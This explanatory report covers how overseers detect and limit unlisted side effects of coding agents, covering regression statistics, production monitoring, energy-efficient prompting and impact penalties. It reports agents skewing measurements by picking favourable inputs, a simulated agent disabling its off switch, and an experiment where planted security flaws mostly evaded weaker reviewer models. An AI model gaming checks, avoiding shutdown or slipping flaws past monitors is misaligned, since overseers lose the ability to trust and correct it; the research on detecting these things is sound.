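The noise is the standard deviation from run to run, and the effect is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many runs, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

The 16 comes from two standard values, as Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains. For a 5% test, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error is the noise × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise/effect)², which makes the multiplier 15.7, or roughly 16.

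If the noise is 3%, detecting a 1% slowdown takes 16 × 3² = 144 runs of each version. If the noise is 0.5%, the same rule gives four runs, which is slightly too few because the rule ignores the uncertainty in estimating noise from so few runs. Four runs have about a 65% chance of detecting the slowdown, and five have about 79%. Reducing the noise is therefore a much faster way to detect the slowdown than adding runs.

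The same rule gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect, which is 4 × noise / √runs. Peng and colleagues used five rounds, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.8 times the noise. Some patches that seemed equally fast may therefore have differed by as much as a single patch's speed varied from round to round.

### When the workload gives too weak a signal

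Repeating a workload helps little when it barely exercises the changed code. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* audits three benchmarks in which agents try to speed up real projects. The researchers replayed each task's reference patch, a human-written optimization, three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
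| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the original code in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference patch met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between replays (percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

SWE-Perf has the least noise of the three benchmarks, but its typical speedup is so small that, by Lehr's rule, confirming it would take more than 10,000 replays. The speedup is probably small because SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, while the other two benchmarks use workloads chosen to exercise the optimized code. An overseer who times only the existing tests could miss a slowdown for the same reason.

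GSO's low number in the third row is less worrying because a patch generally passes only if every selected test runs at least 1.2 times as fast. A patch can therefore fail even if it speeds up every test.

The audit also found that rankings depend on how a benchmark combines its results. Eight submissions appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs in different orders. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which weights the worst results heavily. A single task at the lowest possible score counts as much as 1,000 tasks that match the reference patch. The worst ten of the 498 tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of each submission's score weight. If an overseer combines several workloads into one score, that score may likewise reflect only a few of them.

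### False alarms

Checking each attribute separately avoids that problem but produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. If an overseer tests twenty independent attributes of a harmless patch, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty attributes, a change in any one of them counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter limit requires more runs. Lehr's multiplier rises from 16 at the 5% level to about 30 at 0.25%, so detecting a 1% slowdown with 3% noise takes about 270 runs per version instead of 144.

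Another method, which takes less compute, is to test everything at the 5% level and then repeat only the significant results with fresh runs. A harmless attribute has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests, the same as under the stricter limit. But a real slowdown also has to show up twice. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second test should use more runs.

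Checking the p-value after every run and stopping once it drops below 0.05 also causes false alarms, because each check is another chance for noise to look like a slowdown. Methods designed for early stopping account for this. *AdapBench* (2026) describes one for microbenchmarks, which time small pieces of code and whose full suites can take hours to run. On Java projects, it found the same share of slowdowns as the best fixed schedule in 42% less measurement time, without raising the false-alarm rate.

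### Finding the responsible lines

Once a slowdown is confirmed, a profiler can show which functions take longer than before. The overseer can then undo one block of the patch at a time and repeat the measurement. Goel and colleagues used a similar method with correctness tests to find unneeded edits. In the Astropy case, this would quickly identify the calls to pkg_resources.

The cause is harder to find in production, where one release can contain hundreds of changes. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system for monitoring live software, which regularly samples which functions are running on each server and which functions called them. Suppose function B's share of these samples rises from 9% to 14%, and a recent change modified functions A and E. If the share of samples containing B together with A or E rose from 7% to 11%, that change can account for four of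 the five percentage points.

In one month, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS and suggested causes for 75 of them. Developers confirmed that the real cause was among the top three suggestions for 71 of those 75. Some regressions have no single cause, for example when a new feature arrives through many small changes.

Function-level measurements can also mislead. If an agent moves code from one function to another, the second function seems slower even though the program does the same work. FBDetect therefore checks whether the functions that call the second function, or the class that contains it, also became slower. This check removed 34% of the FrontFaaS and similar regressions that reached it.

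### Before merging or in production?

*Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) notes that a slowdown caught before release affects fewer users, is easier to trace and can be fixed before anyone builds on it. But the paper also reports that code checkers and a large suite of performance tests together still missed some regressions. Meta uses both ServiceLab and FBDetect because it has too few test machines to reproduce the scale and complexity of its live systems, according to Wang, Chow and colleagues in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (2025).

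FBDetect monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services on millions of servers. Its thresholds depend on the service and on how quickly Meta wants an answer.

| Service | Smallest regression reported | Data examined for the regression |
|---|---|---|
| FrontFaaS, fast check | 3% | 3 hours |
| FrontFaaS, sensitive check | 0.005% | 4 hours, plus 6 to confirm |
| Billing service on 16 servers | 0.5% | 1 day, plus 1 to confirm |

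FBDetect can detect a change equal to 0.005% of the service's total processor use because it measures individual functions. If the change comes from a function that uses 0.1% of the total, that function's own use rises by 5%, which is much easier to see. The large number of servers also provides many samples, which helps for the same reason that extra runs do in Lehr's rule.

FrontFaaS has about 800 regressions a year, and about a tenth of them raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%. Together, these small regressions would waste around 4,000 servers if nobody caught them.

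Production data is also full of temporary changes, such as server failures and bursts of traffic. In one month, FBDetect's short-term check found 3.96 million apparent shifts on FrontFaaS and filtered out all but about 200. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the month's 217 reports, and judged 21 of those 70 to be false alarms. Yoon and colleagues consider this many false alarms acceptable because the reports are spread across tens of thousands of developers.

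Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Meta (2026) says its engineers used to either undo the change that caused a regression or ignore the problem. Now a coding agent looks up the affected functions and the responsible change, writes a fix and sends it to the change's author for review. Meta doesn't report how many of these fixes work.

Most projects can't monitor production this way. Astropy runs on its users' computers, so its developers have to rely on tests before release. Testing one change at a time can also miss gradual slowdowns, because any number of 1% slowdowns will pass if the limit is 2%. A few runs comparing the current version with one from a year earlier would reveal a large combined slowdown, even on a machine with noisy timings.

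### Rules instead of measurements

Static-analysis rules need no workload or repeated runs, and they can check code that no test reaches. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 92 such rules to grade agents on improving existing Python code. The rules cover documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and program logic. For example, one limits a function to ten independent paths. None measures running time, memory or energy.

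The benchmark has 188 tasks from real pull requests. In the best of eight agent setups, 70.0% of valid outputs passed checks that the code still had its key functional properties. Among outputs that passed, several setups improved documentation, error handling or library use more than the developers had. On program logic, the agents' average gains ranged from 0 to 1.3 percentage points, all below the developers' 1.5. The models were older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

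The scores are coarse because they count only whether the code satisfies each rule. Reducing a function from 92 paths to 11 would make it much simpler but wouldn't change its score, since it would still exceed the limit of ten. To find tasks, Xue and colleagues used keywords related to these improvements to select developers' merged pull requests, then scored 226,955 file changes from them. The score stayed the same for 93% of the changes, rose for 3.0% and fell for 3.3%. Many of those files probably had little to do with the improvement, but the rules may also have missed real improvements.

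Rules for catching slow or energy-intensive code work best when someone has already measured the effect, as with a ban on pkg_resources. General warnings are less reliable. When Li and colleagues checked performance warnings, fewer than half pointed to a real problem.

### What no procedure finds

Monitoring can't reveal a change in an attribute that nobody chose to measure. FrontFaaS had four serious performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect caught two, but developers didn't act in time. It missed a third because a developer hadn't set up the affected metric to be sent to it. The fourth was a capacity problem unrelated to any code change.

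The measurement procedure can also hide side effects. Peng and colleagues used warm-up runs, which made their measurements steadier but kept import time out of the Astropy results. ServiceLab blocks many calls from test programs to live services so that tests can't do damage. Code that depends on those calls may never run, so any slowdown in it would go unmeasured.

Testing more workloads makes a missed side effect less likely but can't rule one out. If a patch causes no slowdown on 100 workloads chosen at random from real use, it could still slow down about 3% of all workloads, because a sample of 100 would miss a problem that rare about 5% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover new kinds of use that nobody has recorded yet.

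Some costs appear only after the overseer has run the tests. Astropy's developers could not have learned from running any workload in 2018 that setuptools would remove pkg_resources in 2026. But the risk would have been visible if someone had thought to count the outside modules that each repair relied on.

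## Can an agent be made to limit costs that nobody listed?

An agent can only partly be made to limit harmful side effects that nobody listed. An overseer who has thought of a side effect can ask the agent to avoid it, but this is unreliable unless someone also measures the result. For side effects that nobody has thought of, AI researchers have proposed penalizing an agent when its actions change how well its surroundings serve other purposes. This has worked in small simulated worlds. In software, the penalty can only detect a side effect that changes something the overseer measures.

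### Asking for efficient code

The easiest way to deal with a known cost is to mention it in the prompt. In *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*, Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 21 prompts on a small set of EffiBench exercises, then tested the best eight on ten models, in Python and C++. The simplest of the eight tells the model to act as a senior engineer and write energy-efficient code. Others add guidelines or pairs of slow and fast solutions, and three ask the model to revise its first answer to use less energy.

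Depending on the prompt, the ten models' Python code used 9% to 25% less energy in total than with a basic prompt, and their C++ code used 1% to 17% less. Most of the saving came from a few models. With its best prompt, Granite-4.0-H-Small's Python code used half as much energy. Claude 4.5 Haiku's used 39% less and MiniMax M3's 28% less, but none of the other seven models saved more than 11%. Granite probably accounts for most of the C++ saving too, since the prompt that helped it least (4%) also gave the smallest total saving (1%).

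A prompt that saves energy in one setting can waste it in another. Showing Claude 4.5 Haiku three worked examples and then asking for a more efficient version cut the energy use of its Python code by 39% but raised that of its C++ code by about 21%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-OSS-120B to improve its first answer, its Python code used 74% more energy.

In the screening round, the eight prompts had seemed to save 34% to 49%. Picking the best of 21 prompts favors those that scored well by chance, and two of the three models in that round were Granite and MiniMax, which respond unusually well. The final comparison also covers only exercises that every model solved with every prompt, so it can't show whether a prompt made models fail more often. Rekhi and colleagues also note that the prompts used many more tokens, which increases the energy needed to write the code.

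The effect of asking for efficient code can also depend on the hardware. Apsan, Stoico and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models*, had six models solve nine exercises and ran the code on a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. Compared with the basic prompt, a prompt that included guidelines for efficient Python produced code whose median energy use was 12% lower on the Raspberry Pi but 4% higher on the PC. One guideline was to use NumPy, a library for heavy numerical work. Only GPT-4 used it, and those programs used considerably more energy, probably because the exercises were too small for NumPy to save as much energy as it took to load.

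Apsan and colleagues also asked a developer with over seven years' experience in energy-efficient software to improve the human solutions. The expert rewrote four of the nine, since the rest left little to improve. On those four, the expert's code had lower median energy use than any model's code on all three machines. But a few of the 30 combinations of model and prompt beat the expert. On the server, code from Speechless Codellama, an older open model, used 11% less energy than the expert's when the model was given the guidelines. No combination beat the expert on every machine, though, and an overseer couldn't have known in advance which one to choose.

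Some reported energy savings are too small to trust. In *Toward Green Code*, Ashraf, Danish and colleagues (2025) report consistent savings for two small models when a larger model first suggests a strategy, but the average saving is about 0.06%. Their figures imply that programs that ran for six milliseconds drew about 1,000 watts, so something other than the programs must have used nearly all the recorded energy.

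### A list of wasteful patterns and an independent check

Specific feedback removed only part of the inefficiency in Tran and colleagues' C++ trial, and general requests do no better, so an overseer who wants to save energy has to measure each change. Mehditabar and colleagues built this measurement into Dr. Greens, a package of instructions and programs that a coding agent loads. It produced the 258 measured repairs, of which 68.6% saved energy, with a median saving of 24.9%. That figure is for one function on demanding inputs, so a whole program usually saves much less.

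Dr. Greens gives the agent a list of 12 kinds of waste with 65 specific causes, such as building a string piece by piece inside a loop. The agent reads every function and notes anything that resembles an entry on the list. It then checks each possible match against a detailed card, which includes examples of code that looks wasteful but isn't, and drops those that don't fit. Finally, it rewrites the functions where it expects to save the most.

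To find out how much the list contributes, the researchers ran three versions of the tool on three Python projects with two Claude models.

| Version | Repairs measured | Saved energy |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement tools only | 74 | 48 (65%) |
| With the list | 90 | 66 (73%) |
| With the list and a static analyzer | 94 | 63 (67%) |

The success rates are close enough that the differences could be chance. The list mainly helped the agent find more to repair, though the extra repairs usually saved little. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the versions with the list repaired 36 functions that the basic version had missed, with a median saving of 8.2%.

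The agent doesn't choose the inputs for the measurements. Suppose it adds a cache that stores the results of earlier requests. The cache saves energy only if requests repeat, so whoever picks the requests can decide the result. Even an honest agent could skew the result by trying several inputs and reporting the one with the clearest improvement.

In Dr. Greens, a separate model proposes eight demanding inputs for each function, and the tool keeps four that use the most energy on the original code and together run at least 40% of the function's statements. A verifier then runs the old and new versions on these inputs and some edge cases, and compares the returned values, any changes to the arguments, the printed output and the files written. It measures energy only if everything matches. The agent can't resubmit a repair after a measured result, so it can't keep trying until noise produces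 an apparent saving. The researchers also remeasured every repair after the agent had finished.

This procedure makes it hard to fake an energy saving, but it may exaggerate the size of real ones. The inputs that use the most energy on the original code are likely to be the ones that code handles worst, and ordinary users may rarely supply them. The verifier also doesn't measure memory, so a repair that saves energy by storing far more data would count as a success. Adding a memory check would still leave out any other side effects that nobody had listed.

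### Penalizing change in general

A designer can deduct reward when a robot breaks a vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and that nobody can list every accident. An impact measure instead penalizes changes to the surroundings in general, which steers the robot toward ways of doing its task that disturb little else.

Defining change is the hard part. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which one description of a room would treat as constant and another as always changing. In code, the number of lines changed is a poor measure. Deleting one line broke Astropy's version check, while renaming a variable can alter a hundred lines without affecting anyone.

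Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices, a baseline to compare with and a way to measure the distance from it. The agent maximizes:

task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The number β sets how strongly the penalty counts. If walking around a vase takes only a little longer, even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent will make one only if the reward outweighs the penalty.

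Their distance, relative reachability, measures how many future situations the agent has put out of reach. Each situation scores γⁿ if the agent can reach it in n steps, where γ is at most 1, and 0 if the agent can't reach it. The distance is the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline. With γ at 0.9, a situation two steps away scores 0.81, so making it unreachable adds 0.81 to the total before averaging. In a simulated room, an agent without the penalty took the shortest route and pushed a box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With the penalty, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

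Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and scores each action *a* as follows:

penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

Q₁(a) is how well the agent could do on the first auxiliary goal if it took the action and then pursued that goal. Q₁(nothing) is how well it could do if it did nothing for a step instead. The scale is the sum of the "nothing" values, and λ plays the same role as β. An action has no penalty if it leaves the agent as able to pursue every auxiliary goal as doing nothing would.

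Turner and colleagues tested this in five small simulated worlds, where an agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, undo its rescue of a vase or block a moving pallet. The full method avoided all five side effects. An ordinary agent avoided two, and the version of relative reachability they tested avoided three. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the experiment that varied their number. Turner and colleagues explain that goals overlap, because a broken or trapped object interferes with many of them.

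### A repository as the surroundings

For a coding agent, the natural baseline is the unedited repository. The auxiliary goals could be the code's other uses, represented by its existing benchmarks, its import time and the programs that depend on it. Suppose three patches each fix a bug and earn a reward of 1, and the overseer measures speed on three other benchmarks. The unedited code scores 1 on each benchmark, so the scale is 3.

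| Option | Speed on the three benchmarks | Penalty / scale | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Small repair | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Repair that adds a heavy module | 0.50, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Repair that also speeds up the code | 1.50, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.833 |

The small repair scores highest, although nobody told the agent to avoid heavy modules. If λ is 6, adding the heavy module would score −0.2, worse than leaving the bug.

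This example differs from the original method. It scores how fast the code is after the patch, while attainable utility preservation scores how well the agent could still do afterwards. Version control makes nearly every edit reversible, so an agent that doubles the running time could restore the old speed by undoing the patch, and the slowdown would barely raise a penalty on lost options. Users would still wait longer until someone noticed and undid the patch, so measuring present performance makes more sense for code.

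The choice of benchmarks can decide which patch looks best. In the Astropy case, a speed test on ordinary version numbers would penalize GPT's and Qwen's repair. The developer's repair wrongly accepts a beta version that the unedited code rejects, so a test on that version would penalize the developer's repair. Claude's repair matches or nearly matches the unedited code on both tests, so it would have the lowest penalty if the overseer used both.

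An agent that works on a project for months also needs a rule for updating the baseline against which its side effects are measured. Krakovna and colleagues show how the obvious rules fail. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish off a conveyor belt at a sushi restaurant to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the room. A coding agent with this baseline would have a reason to revert other developers' work. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back so that it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. In a repository, this means comparing each patch with the code just before it.

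Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, however. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a penalty measured against that outcome wouldn't discourage spilling coffee in the car. In code, the unedited repository might be corrupting users' data or depend on a module that is about to be removed. A patch that keeps that dependency looks harmless compared with the code it replaces.

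### Adjusting the penalty after each failure

Someone still has to choose λ. The agent ignores side effects if λ is too low and does nothing useful if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the fixed value with one that changes as the agent works. It also replaces the Q values with any scores an overseer can get, such as ratings from weaker models that review each option. Benchmark results would also qualify.

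For each task, the agent has several options, including a cautious one that serves as the baseline. The method picks the option with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty, where the penalty adds up how far each reviewer's score for the option differs from its score for the baseline. It then updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the chosen option turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the failure rate the overseer will accept, and η is the step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, each failure raises λ by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015. So 19 successes cancel one failure, which keeps the long-run failure rate at or below one in 20.

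Overman and Bayati prove that after T tasks:

failure rate ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Here λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and L is a value high enough that the method always picks the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline never causes harm. While λ is at or above L, there are no failures and λ falls, so it can never rise more than one step above L. Every failure pushes λ up, so this ceiling limits the number of failures. If L is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the second term adds 3.7 percentage points after 300 tasks and 0.4 after 3,000. The bound holds even if someone picks the tasks to make the method fail.

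Overman and Bayati tested the method on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each task, with the minimal one as the baseline. In about half the tasks, the researchers secretly instructed it to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten reviewers, all calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

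The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows the expected share of tasks solved if the overseer had ignored the reviewers. Instead, it would have picked the thorough patch at random, just often enough to get the same flaw rate, and the minimal patch otherwise.

| Condition | Flawed patches chosen | Tasks solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
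| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed near or below its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it solved at most 1.2 percentage points more tasks than random choice would have, about four in 300. It seems to have met its targets mostly by picking the thorough patch less often, and there was little sign that the reviewers could tell which thorough patches had flaws. It also stayed near its targets with a single reviewer, though less precisely.

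The other experiment used text adventure games in which people had labeled the unethical choices, and the reviewers seem to have helped more there. In one game, with a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent's game reward did not fall (55.5 against 54.0). With a target of 5%, the reward dropped to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 for always taking the most ethical option.

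This guarantee is difficult to apply to hidden costs because the method needs feedback after each task on whether the choice was harmful. In the SWE-bench experiment, the researchers had that feedback because they had planted the flaws. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens only slightly if the feedback arrives late or contains random errors that average out to zero. But if nobody measures memory, every memory problem counts as a success, and that error doesn't average out. The penalty may still discourage a cost that nobody listed, but the guarantee covers only harms that someone eventually detects.

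The proof also assumes that every other option differs from the baseline in at least one score. If a slow patch gets the same scores as the minimal one, its penalty is zero, and no value of λ will keep the agent from choosing it.

### Costs that no benchmark reflects

That assumption is harder to meet in software than in Turner and colleagues' simulations. Five random goals were enough there because an agent in a small room needs the same few squares and objects for almost anything it might do. Functions in a codebase are more separate, so a patch that slows down one function doesn't affect the results of benchmarks that never call it. Random benchmarks would be better at catching side effects that spread, such as a slow import, which delays every program that loads the library.

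Turner and colleagues expect that in more complex settings, the auxiliary goals would need to be somewhat related to the task. They also argue that one goal can replace many separate warnings, since an agent that preserves its ability to make things with a machine will avoid anything that damages the machine. Similarly, a benchmark of import time catches heavy modules, needless file reads and any other cause of slow loading. The overseer therefore has to name only the uses that matter, a much shorter list than everything that could harm them.

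Developers should also keep the benchmarks away from the agent, for the same reason as the inputs in Dr. Greens. Training an agent on the benchmarks makes them part of what it optimizes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes then applies to whatever they leave out.

### Changes the overseer wants

In the worked example, the penalty counts improvements as well as losses, so the repair that made the code 50% faster on one benchmark ranked below the small repair. Turner and colleagues chose this design because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In their simulation, the agent penalized only for losses did disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all change can also prevent changes people want.

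A speedup rarely helps a coding agent avoid correction, so for most repositories an overseer could reasonably penalize only losses. Large improvements may still be worth flagging for review, since a patch can be fast because it skips necessary work.

The fix itself is also a change, since Astropy's unedited code raises an error on 0.12dev and any repair that works behaves differently on that input. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by setting β low enough for the task reward to outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette. But they picked β by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, and that measure counted the side effects. An overseer facing a hidden side effect has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which requires only that the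 overseer can recognize a finished task.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes another design, by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first. The agent reduces side effects only as far as it can within an allowed loss of task performance. If the allowed loss for a bug fix is zero, the agent would gather patches that pass the tests and then choose the one that changes the other benchmarks least. This suits cases of neglect, where fast and slow patches pass equally well. The agent would never leave a bug in place to avoid a penalty, but it would accept an enormous slowdown if every passing patch caused one.

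### Small edits and slow drift

A penalty on the number of changed lines would discourage the unrequested edits that Goel and colleagues found, but it would barely penalize a one-line import that doubles a program's loading time. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid this problem because they measure an edit's consequences instead of its size. They can heavily penalize a single harmful line without penalizing a large refactoring that changes no benchmark result.

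Penalties for side effects are less able to catch harm that builds up slowly. If each patch is compared with the code just before it, fifty 1% slowdowns bring fifty small penalties, and the agent may judge each one worth accepting. A comparison with last year's version would reflect the total slowdown, but it would also penalize the agent for everything other developers had changed since then. An overseer could run both comparisons but score the agent only on the one with the code just before the patch.

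Measurement noise causes a related problem. A harmless patch will seem to change every benchmark slightly, and because the penalty adds up absolute differences, these changes can't cancel out. The more benchmarks there are, the larger the patch's penalty. Dr. Greens ignores energy differences below its noise floor. A penalty could do the same, but it would then also ignore a real 1% slowdown on a machine whose timings vary by 3%.

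Computing time also limits how much an overseer can check. Exact relative reachability compares every possible situation with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond simple grids. Benchmarks take less time, but the agent has to run them several times for each candidate patch. An agent can also miss harms that arrive late. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, a version of their agent that looked only one step ahead disabled its off switch, because the shutdown it was avoiding was still two steps away. The versions that passed this test used a perfect model of the simulated world to look further ahead, and nobody has such a model of how people will use a piece of software.

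## How should agents and overseers weigh a side effect against the task?

Whether to merge a patch that causes a 1% slowdown depends on how much the code runs. On a service that uses thousands of processor cores, the slowdown can cost more within a week than avoiding it would, while on a script that runs once a day it costs less than a cent a year. An agent that sees only the code often can't tell how much it runs, so the agent should usually report the size of the slowdown to someone who can.

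An overseer could put a price on a side effect and add it to the other costs. Alternatively, the overseer could set a limit on the side effect of any change, accept only changes that make nothing worse, or decide case by case after the agent reports the side effect. The table applies these rules to the two programs. In both, the overseer can accept an agent's bug fix that slows the program by 1%, or have a developer spend four hours on a fix that doesn't slow it.

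| Rule | Service on 10,000 cores | Script run once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Price the cost and add it up | Pay for the faster version | Accept the agent's fix |
| Allow slowdowns of up to 2% | Accept the agent's fix | Accept the agent's fix |
| Accept nothing that worsens anything | Pay for the faster version | Pay for the faster version |
| Report the cost to the overseer | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the overseer |

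### Adding up the cost

The four hours are a one-time saving, while the slowdown costs money for as long as the code runs. Assume that a developer's time costs $100 an hour and a processor core costs $0.03 an hour, including hardware and electricity. If the service is 1% slower and has no spare capacity, its owner needs 100 more cores:

100 cores × 8,760 hours × $0.03 = $26,280 a year

That is $72 a day, so the slowdown cancels the $400 saved on labor in less than six days.

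The owner does not pay for the harm from the extra emissions. To estimate that harm, assume that each busy core draws 10 watts, that generating a kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and that each tonne does $200 of harm. The script in the table takes one minute on one core.

| | Service | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Labor saved, once | $400 | $400 |
| Extra processor time per year | 876,000 core-hours | 0.06 core-hours |
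| Cost to the owner per year | $26,280 | $0.002 |
| Extra emissions per year | 3.5 tonnes | 0.2 grams |
| Cost of emissions to others per year | $700 | Under $0.0001 |

The service's owner bears about 97% of the total cost, and would bear 88% even if a tonne of carbon dioxide did $1,000 of harm. An owner who knows about this slowdown therefore has plenty of reason to remove it out of self-interest. The main obstacle is that nobody has measured it.

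For the script, the largest cost could be the time a person spends waiting. If someone waits for it every day, the extra 0.6 seconds add up to less than four minutes a year, worth about $6 at the developer's wage. That is more than 3,000 times the cost of the processor time, although few people could do anything useful with 0.6 seconds.

The result depends mostly on how many cores run the code and for how long. A 1% slowdown costs $2.63 per core per year, so over one year the agent's fix is cheaper on a service with fewer than about 150 cores. Over three years, the limit is about 50. The price of a core-hour matters less, because doubling it would only halve these limits, while services range from a single core to millions. If the 1% is the slowdown of one function that uses 1% of the service's processor time, rather than of the whole service, the yearly cost on 10,000 cores drops from $26,280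 to $263.

Dollar values work badly for side effects that have no market price. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no link between tangled code and later failures, so a dollar value for tangled code would be close to a guess. Adding it to a well-measured electricity bill would make the total look more precise than it is.

### Budgets and vetoes

A budget works best when harm begins abruptly at some limit. A game that draws 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each one. If a frame already takes 16.6 milliseconds, a 1% slowdown makes it late, and a penalty per millisecond would not account for the missed deadline.

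Most slowdowns have no such limit, and then a budget treats everything below it as harmless. A 2% budget lets through the slowdown that costs $26,280 a year. It also doesn't stop smaller slowdowns from adding up. An overseer can prevent this with a single budget for the whole year, but a few trivial changes in January might then use up the allowance that an important fix needs in November.

One possible rule is to accept only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. This rule protects the large service, but for the daily script it would require $400 of labor to save a fifth of a cent a year. It would also block many necessary repairs, since Chen and Shang judged that developers could have avoided or reduced few of the regressions they examined. False alarms would block harmless patches too.

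The rule is more useful for choosing between patches that all fix the bug. If one patch is slower than another and no better in any other respect, the agent can discard it without asking anyone. This won't always leave just one patch. In Astropy's case, the fastest patch mishandled some beta versions that the slower ones handled correctly.

### When the cost falls on users

The owner of a service bears the consequences when it is slow, but the maintainers of a library mostly don't. Economists have studied this kind of problem since Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes the standard example, a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors. The factory is worth more to its owner than to society as a whole, because the owner's accounts leave out the damage. According to Coase, most economists who followed Pigou concluded that the owner should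 be liable for it. An owner who is liable, or who pays a tax equal to the damage (now known as a Pigouvian tax), produces smoke only when doing so is worth more than the harm.

Suppose a slow patch to a library costs each of its 10,000 users $1 a year, and the maintainer could avoid this with four hours of work, worth $400. Without a tax, the maintainer saves $400 by leaving the patch as it is, and the users lose $10,000 a year. A tax equal to the users' loss would make it cheaper for the maintainer to do the work. With only 100 users, the tax would be $100 a year. If the library will be obsolete within four years, leaving the patch alone would then be cheaper both for the maintainer and overall.

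A tax like this would suit few open-source libraries. Many maintainers are volunteers who give their work away, so they aren't paid for the value of a bug fix or charged for the harm of a slowdown. Charging them for the harm without paying them for the benefit would give them a reason to stop fixing bugs.

Coase argues that asking only how to restrain the party causing harm overlooks the harm that restraint does to that party. Protecting neighbors from a factory's smoke harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In the library's case, sparing users the slowdown takes the maintainer four hours, and users who need the bug fix may have to wait longer for it. Users can also sometimes avoid the slowdown with less effort than the maintainer can. Ansible's developers, for example, stopped importing pkg_resources rather than wait for a faster version.

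Other economists derived the Coase theorem from Coase's article. Roughly, if bargaining costs nothing and nobody is too poor to take part, the people involved will agree on an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. If the maintainer is free to publish slow code, the 10,000 users can pay four cents each for the four hours of work. If the users have a right to fast code, the maintainer does the work unpaid. The library ends up fast in both cases, and the legal right only determines whether the maintainer is paid.

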